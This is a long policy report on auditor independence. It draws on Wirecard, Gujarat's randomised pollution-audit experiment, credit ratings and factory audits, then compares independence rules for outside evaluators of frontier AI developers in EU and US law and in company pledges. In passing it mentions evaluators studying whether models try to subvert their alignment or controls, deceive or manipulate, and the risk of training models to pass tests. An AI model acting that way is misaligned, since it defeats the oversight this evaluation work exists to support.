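### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main stock index. EY approved its accounts for about a decade, while journalists and investors accused Wirecard of inventing business in Asia. In June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Within days, the company conceded that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

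The Wirecard cash was supposedly in trustee accounts in Asia. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, without confirming directly with the Singapore bank said to hold much of the money. An auditor can report a scope limitation only if it recognises that its evidence is inadequate. EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. An auditor might approve false accounts because it was deceived or because it trusted its client too much, so the approval alone doesn't show that EY lacked independence.

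The EU's rules on non-audit services, fees and auditor rotation had applied since 2016, and Germany had a public audit regulator. The rotation rule did not yet require EY to give up the Wirecard audit. Until 2019, Wirecard had no audit committee because its whole supervisory board oversaw the auditor.

A separate investigation came closer to exposing the fraud. In October 2019, the supervisory board hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, to examine the allegations. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether much of the disputed business was genuine, partly because it lacked documents from Wirecard's partners. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence, which could have falsely reassured investors who did not know that KPMG had been unable to verify the business.

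The rule on missing evidence did eventually work. When two banks in the Philippines disowned documents about the €1.9 billion, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard collapsed. By then, several approved sets of accounts had included the cash. In 2021, Germany abolished its extensions to the ten-year limit on audit firms' tenure and increased auditors' liability. Its audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

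### The audit fee and the next appointment

Auditors are still "paid and supervised by the companies they audit," in the words of TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022). American rules would now stop Andersen, Enron's auditor, from selling the company much of its $27 million of non-audit work, but would still let it earn $25 million for the audit. Audit committees take the decision about the auditor away from managers but keep it within the company. Field experiments have gone further by having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor.

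None of the rules deals directly with the allegiance effect either. The auditors in Moore's experiment owned no shares in the imaginary company and sold it no services, yet they approved its accounting somewhat more often when they imagined it had hired them.

The EU's ten-year limit, which American firms don't have, reduces what an audit firm can lose by objecting. With an annual fee of €25 million, a firm could lose €225 million of future audit fees in its first year and none in its last. But even in its last year, a European firm has a reason to stay on good terms with the client, because once its term as auditor ends, it can sell the client the consulting services that the rules had banned.

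## Taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the client

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Because a second team can remeasure a factory's pollution, they could count false reports directly.

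### Gujarat's audit market

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

The system had safeguards much like those in financial auditing. Audit teams needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

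They were not enough. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

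### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
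3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In these back-checks, they arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

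Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### False reports and actual emissions

The problem was clearest in readings for airborne particles. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% belonged there. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors simply wrote down a safe number.

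| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False "compliant" readings (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Particles: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particles: back-check readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

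The new system removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings, but the auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

The gap between audits and back-checks was much smaller in the new system, and plants' behavior probably doesn't explain the difference. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so they could have run their cleaning equipment only for the audit, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. But plants in the new system could do the same and had more reason to.

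The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant was no longer their customer, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems, those from plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

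About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme values were real.

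Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because an accurate report was likely to lead to severe penalties only for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

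### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors and pays them well but never checks their work, they can collect the fee without measuring anything, and can take a bribe as well.

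The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend and to the old system. This suggests that auditors were still under-reporting in the first year, despite random assignment, a flat fee and back-checks.

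The evidence for the bonus is weaker than the evidence for the package because the researchers did not randomise who received the bonus. They also showed auditors how the accuracy formula applied to their first-year readings. Learning that their accuracy was being measured may have made auditors more careful even without the money.

The package also changed whom the auditor worked for, which matters because of the allegiance effect. Random assignment stops a client from choosing a sympathetic auditor, but Murrie's randomly assigned experts still leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. The Gujarat experiment can't separate the effect of changing whom the auditor worked for from the effects of the financial changes. It also dealt with faked measurements, a much cruder fault than favouring one side in a close judgment.

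### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. Because a court had created the audit system, a court also had to approve the changes, which took until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

The back-checks had not started by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the experiment. Officials examined the audit reports at their desks instead. None of them explained why, though 3ie suggests the cause may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

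Gujarat therefore adopted a system that nobody had tested. Desk reviews can catch an inconsistent report, but an invented reading just under the limit looks normal on paper. The 80% reduction in false readings is a result for the full package and doesn't show how well the adopted version works.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it. India's national government introduced its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025, well over a decade after the experiment. The rules bar auditors with financial, family or consulting ties to a project and provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies can also hire registered auditors themselves, and the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment creates, as Mongabay India's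 *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out. The rules therefore still allow the arrangement that had produced the false reports, in which companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies once charged investors to see their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those changes, a bond's issuer paid for its Moody's rating, while investors paid for its S&P rating.

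*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

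The study shows that S&P's ratings rose, but not whether the old or the new ratings were more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default, and predicted it earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. A contract with the issuer may give an agency more private information, so some of the higher ratings may have been corrections.

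Both explanations may be partly right. The increase for bonds with weak credit fits either one, because private information is probably worth most for those bonds. The link with larger fees fits a conflict of interest better. Bonsall's result is still a warning to reformers, because a client that no longer chooses its examiner may also share less information. An assigned reviewer would need a right to the information that clients give voluntarily to reviewers they hire.

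### The American plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Under Senator Al Franken's amendment, a board with a majority of investor representatives would have chosen the agency for each product's first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought further ratings from agencies it chose.

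Negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the plan with a study. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to create an assignment system after the study only if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC did not adopt the system.

Opponents argued that agencies with a guaranteed supply of work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved. These objections are reasonable, but the way Congress wrote the law probably contributed as much as these objections to the plan's failure. The law gave the SEC discretion to drop the idea without having to show that it would not work.

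Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business. But he argues that ending the issuer's choice would not be enough to make ratings more accurate. The Gujarat reform offers some support for this, since the reformers also paid auditors to be accurate and checked whether they were.

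### Factory audits and the people who do them

Big brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations of labour and safety codes. Sometimes the brand pays and sometimes the supplier does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

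They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male. Changing who pays would not fix the problems of training and team composition.

Nobody assigned these auditors or payments at random, and nobody re-measured the factories. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones found last time. The pattern on payment matches the Gujarat result, but it is much weaker evidence of causation.

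### Conditions for assignment to work

Gujarat's auditors were measuring something with a right answer. Suppose 20% of auditors falsify their results, and a back-check contradicts a dishonest auditor half the time but an honest one only 5% of the time. An auditor contradicted by a back-check then has a 71% chance of being dishonest. If auditors are instead making a judgment on which honest experts disagree 30% of the time, that chance falls to 29%. Punishing auditors on that basis would mostly punish honest ones, and might teach all of them to write what they expected the second expert to write.

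Back-checks were also cheap, at about $180 per plant per year according to a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A regulator doesn't need to repeat every visit, because an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. Rerunning an AI capability test can be similarly cheap if the second team has the same model, but repeating METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic would cost about as much as the original.

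Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's audit teams had similar qualifications and filled in a standard report, and more firms volunteered than the experiment needed. If only three organisations could do a job, each would audit the same client every third year on average. The client couldn't reward an auditor with more work, but the auditor could still grow familiar with the client's staff.

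Finally, someone needs the power to impose the auditor and act on the report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the study submitted none each year. A company that undergoes audits voluntarily can decline an auditor it doesn't like.

Whoever assigns auditors in the client's place can also pick a lenient one. Debadityo Sinha of Vidhi Legal, an Indian policy group, told Mongabay India that the agency overseeing auditors under the 2025 rules could yield to industry or government if it is not independent. Gujarat's software reduces this risk by leaving officials no choice over who audits whom.

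### Less expert or less diligent auditors

A client usually knows which auditors understand its business, and that knowledge goes unused when auditors are assigned by lottery. This mattered little for checking a textile plant's chimney, but it matters more if an auditor needs months to learn how a client works, as new audit firms in Italy apparently did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields should last longer than a year. The authority could also restrict each draw to auditors with the right expertise, though if very few qualify, familiarity between auditors and clients becomes a problem again.

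An assigned auditor may also work less hard, since it can't win more clients by doing well. Reputation had some value even in Gujarat's old market, where the researchers found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more, but it wasn't enough to keep auditors honest. In the new system, the back-checks and later the bonus gave auditors a different reason to do the work properly. An authority that assigns auditors for a flat fee and never checks their work removes the incentive to build a reputation without replacing it.

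The reform may also help less where auditors are already fairly honest. Gujarat's largest polluters had to use engineering colleges and similar institutions as auditors, which the experiment did not test. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues speculate that these mostly non-profit bodies care more about their reputations and have less reason to distort results for business, but they had no data on how accurate those audits were.

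## Independence rules in AI laws, pledges and evaluators' policies

Gujarat's regulator could impose an auditor on a factory and cut off its electricity if the factory failed to submit an audit. As of December 2026, the main AI laws, bills and pledges in the EU and the US all let developers choose their own reviewers. They differ more in what a reviewer may see, who controls the report and what a developer risks by breaking the rules.

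### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their most serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance some other way.

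Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that ignores part of the code loses its easiest defence, but it can be fined only if it has also breached the Act.

The code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. "Dependence" is open to interpretation. A fee that a small nonprofit needs to survive could be a negligible part of a large consultancy's income. "Operational dependence" might include needing access to the developer's unreleased models, or only sharing staff and systems with the developer.

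Signatories must appoint such evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or unless they search early and find nobody qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. An exception like this is hard to avoid because so few specialists are available, but the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified.

Developers must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Many reviewers now get only a few days. Developers also must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

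Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to their confidentiality obligations. Reviewers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start, so those obligations could have more effect on what gets published than the evaluators' control does.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose outside reviews but not to commission them. They must publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model, they must report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

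SB 53 does not define an independent evaluator, so a developer can list a paid contractor and a government institute under the same heading. Each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk, can cost the developer up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law. Neither law requires an outside audit, though New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois goes furthest among the states, requiring yearly audits from 2028.

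Congress may override some of these laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording of a draft federal bill could displace several state laws, including three aimed at frontier developers.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an audit every year. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

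The Act's independence rules resemble those of financial auditing. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to in the year after it. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It may still sell the platform unrelated services or audit its accounts. In the first round of audits, Google and Meta both used EY, which already audited both groups' accounts.

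The platform has much less control over scope, because the audit covers all its main duties under the Act. The platform must give the auditor the relevant data and access to its premises, and may not obstruct or unduly influence the work. The auditor has to explain anything it could not examine. The platform publishes the report within three months and may remove confidential passages, but regulators receive the full version with reasons for each removal. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

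The first reports appeared in late 2024, and many gave a negative overall opinion, so auditors chosen and paid by the platforms were willing to publish unfavorable findings. But a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can reflect anything from a paperwork fault to a serious failure. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left some of the most disputed questions unanswered.

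Audit firms had complained that the law gave them too few benchmarks. For example, platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but the Act does not specify how many hours or days count as timely. Several auditors used definitions that the platform supplied. Even with an independent auditor, a platform that defines "timely" as within a week can pass an audit that it would fail if the limit were a day.

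Critics also object that auditors often checked whether a platform had carried out a risk assessment but paid less attention to whether the assessment's conclusions were right. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a proposal, that auditors could become dependent on a handful of very large clients. Outsiders can't tell from the published opinions whether that has happened. Without back-checks like those in Gujarat, they don't know how many of the other opinions should have been negative.

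### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill was still in committee in September.

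The bill has two kinds of review. The lighter one is a yearly compliance audit for developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer hires the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. This lets a developer influence the scope of the audit years in advance by promising little, although the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework.

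The auditor would get timely access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. In return, the developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and restrict note-taking. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

The final report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, which would let outsiders check for ties that a general statement about "some staff" would not identify. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must describe and justify its redactions and keep the removed material for at least five years.

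The bill is less clear about which version of the audit the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to settle this, because officials who see only the public version can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

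Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without the required audit could cost $365 million. That would ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold, but it's about 0.7% of the income of one that earns $50 billion a year.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years would also face a stricter review. Each would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The developer would choose the organization from a list that the government controls.

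These verifiers would have stronger rights over their reports than any current reviewer of AI developers appears to have. They would submit a report at least every six months, to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any material limit on scope or access. This requirement is borrowed from scope limitations in financial auditing, but without the rule that a serious limitation prevents a clean opinion.

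A verifier can lose its licence if a developer it has approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a reason to criticise its client that most reviewers lack. It may also encourage verifiers to protect their licences by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

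The bill would require verifiers to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but its 22 definitions include neither "independence" nor "financial interest". The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Those rules could determine whether a consultancy that earns money installing a developer's models qualifies as a verifier. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the new audit industry stays independent of the companies it audits.

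### Pledges by the White House and the developers

AI companies have also made commitments without waiting for Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic summarises it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because either would do, a company could keep that pledge with one narrow test of one model.

Anthropic's October 2026 criteria for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models as well as independence. The rule against financial or operational dependence closely resembles the EU code's and is open to interpretation in the same way. Anthropic also decides who meets the criteria.

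When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. Its broader rules on outside review are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose February version covers how to select reviewers, when to bring them in, what access to give them and what their reviews should contain. But the policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can rewrite rules it finds inconvenient. It revised the policy four times between September 2023 and February 2026.

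OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover scoping, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, and so address most of the powers that a developer has over its reviewer.

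The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", studying whether its models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

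NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the original pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The pilot can satisfy the Accord's loose wording and still fall well short of employee-level access.

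Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It used that right within weeks, telling the public by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from Nightingale said that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The right didn't widen Apollo's access, but it lets Apollo warn the public not to take a missing finding as reassurance.

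### METR's terms and the evaluators' own standard

METR set out its terms in *Our approach to risk assessment* on 14 October 2026. They include the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR used this right in its November assessment of Anthropic.

These terms make it hard for a company to hide that it has removed something, but they do much less to limit what it can remove. EconoTimes describes Anthropic as keeping the power to redact "certain sensitive findings", but according to METR's own reports, that power covers any non-public information, which is almost everything a reviewer inside the company learns. METR also found that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

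If a company breaks the terms, METR's main remedy is to tell the public, but doing so puts METR's future access at risk. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its terms may become the model for much of the industry.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a common standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It requires that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist restates these rules as specific questions.

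Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's questions have many gaps. For example, they cover whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they used to or are about to. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Another METR employee, credited on its report about four developers, had recently left OpenAI, one of the four. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

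AEF-1 also forbids the developer under review from controlling the evaluator. It does not forbid control by the developer's competitors, but the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a reader of a harsh report on OpenAI would want to know who owns shares in the firm that wrote it.

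The standard's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers a job offer, but its checklist doesn't ask about one. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the METR case comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently thought readers should know. A less scrupulous evaluator could answer every question on the checklist truthfully and leave the job offer out. Two more questions, on past employment and current job talks, would prevent that omission with almost no extra work.

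Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 does nothing about access dependence. Nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so readers learn little when one discloses it.

### The terms side by side

| Text | Who picks and pays | Scope | Access | Publication | If the developer breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer picks; evaluator must not depend on it financially | The model's most serious risks | Adequate, with 20 working days suggested | Evaluator, within confidentiality duties | Loses its easiest defence; fines for breaching the AI Act |
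| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer picks, if it wants a reviewer | Developer decides | None owed | Developer reports any outside involvement | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York |
| Digital Services Act | Platform picks and pays | All the platform's main duties | Relevant data and premises | Platform, with the full text to regulators | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer picks and may pay, but not by result | The developer's own framework | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Developer, with reasons for redactions | Up to $1 million a day |
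| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer picks from licensed bodies; funding rules to follow | Whether safeguards are adequate | Unredacted material on request | Report goes to government and developer together | Rests partly on Commerce's future rules |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic picks; METR takes no fee | By agreement | Similar to an employee's | METR, after redactions | No fixed penalty |
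| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI picks | By agreement | Limited to the agreed work | Assessors may describe their limits | Dispute procedure |

Apart from the Digital Services Act, the laws with the clearest penalties have the least detailed rules on who counts as independent. California and New York can fine a developer for misreporting its use of third parties, but any outside body counts as a third party. Anthropic's criteria and the EU code define independence more strictly, but the penalties behind them are weaker or less direct.

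### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed independence rules for AI auditing, a profession that barely exists yet, in a January 2026 paper. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also called for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

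Under the paper's proposal, developers would lose much of their control over an audit's scope. Auditors would choose their own measures and widen the work if they found something unexpected. They would examine the whole company, including its security and safety decision-making, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if someone steals it or managers ignore a warning. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public might see a redacted report, while the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full one.

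An auditor would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when one of them stopped being true. A developer that replaced its April model in July could then no longer advertise the April model's review.

To show readers how much an audit can establish, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in the paper |
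|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best current practice, and a starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust while examining the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
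| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as the use of extensive non-public data and staff interviews. But METR studied how fast AI was speeding up research, only one of the questions a company-wide audit would cover.

Several of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably win some of the work if audits became routine. This suggests that people outside the field should help decide what the final standards require. It doesn't make the proposals wrong, and their strict independence rules would constrain these organisations too.

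A published assurance level would show how much the auditor had to rely on the developer's word, but not what the auditor stood to gain from the developer. A well-paid firm hoping for next year's contract could reach AAL-2 if the developer opened its records, while a volunteer with no ties to the company might never get past AAL-1 without such access.

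## Which safeguards would work for audits of AI developers

No single safeguard limits all five powers that a developer usually holds over its own review. For example, banning auditors from owning the developer's shares does not stop the developer from setting a narrow scope.

Many safeguards from older fields also depend on conditions that AI reviewing does not yet meet. In this table, "now" means a developer and a reviewer could write the safeguard into a contract today and carry it out with existing staff and methods.

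| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it needs | Ready for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Picking a lenient reviewer or rewarding one with more work | Several able teams, and power to impose one | Not yet |
| Pooled fund or levy | The same, plus dependence on one developer's fees | Steady money and managers the developers don't control | With changes |
| Insurer as client | A client that gains from a lenient finding | Insurers willing to cover catastrophes | Not yet |
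| Licensed private verifiers | Incompetent or dishonest reviewers | A licensing body, and someone other than the developer to choose | With changes |
| Ban on shares and side business | Financial ties | Full declarations from the reviewer and its staff | Now |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the developer | Staff who accept the limit | Now, for lead reviewers |
| Rotation | Familiarity with the developer | Replacements with the same skills | With changes |
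| Required minimum scope | Leaving out risky areas | An agreed list and power to enforce it | Not yet |
| Reported limitations | Readers overestimating what the review covered | The right to publish them | Now |
| Right to widen the inquiry | Leaving out risky areas | Reserved time and access | Now, for part of the work |
| Validated tests | Unreliable methods | Many problems with known answers | With changes |
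| Blinding | The allegiance effect | Work that doesn't reveal the client | With changes |
| Repeat checks by a second team | Misreported results | The same model, and questions with right answers | Now, for capability tests |
| No veto right | Suppressed reports | A contract term | Now |
| Described redactions | Unannounced removals | A contract term | Now |
| Notice when a reviewer is dropped | Opinion shopping | A public register | Now |

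### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Suppose a developer can choose among four qualified teams. Three of them each pass 20% of unsafe systems, and the fourth passes 40%. If every developer in the earlier example of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems picks the fourth team, a system with a published pass has a 69% chance of being safe. If the team is drawn by lot instead, unsafe systems pass 25% of the time on average, and that chance rises to 78%.

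Nobody currently has the power to make an AI developer accept an auditor chosen by random draw. A developer could volunteer, but it would probably write the list of audit teams and could pull out if it disliked the result. In a narrow speciality, the list might contain only two or three names. Random assignment is also unproven on its own, because the Gujarat experiment combined it with central payment and unannounced back-checks.

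A pooled fund would need less legal power. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers. Reviewers could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

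The leading developers can afford this. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put an average of at least $200 million a year into evaluation, four times the top of that range. A developer would find it harder to give up the choice of reviewer than to pay.

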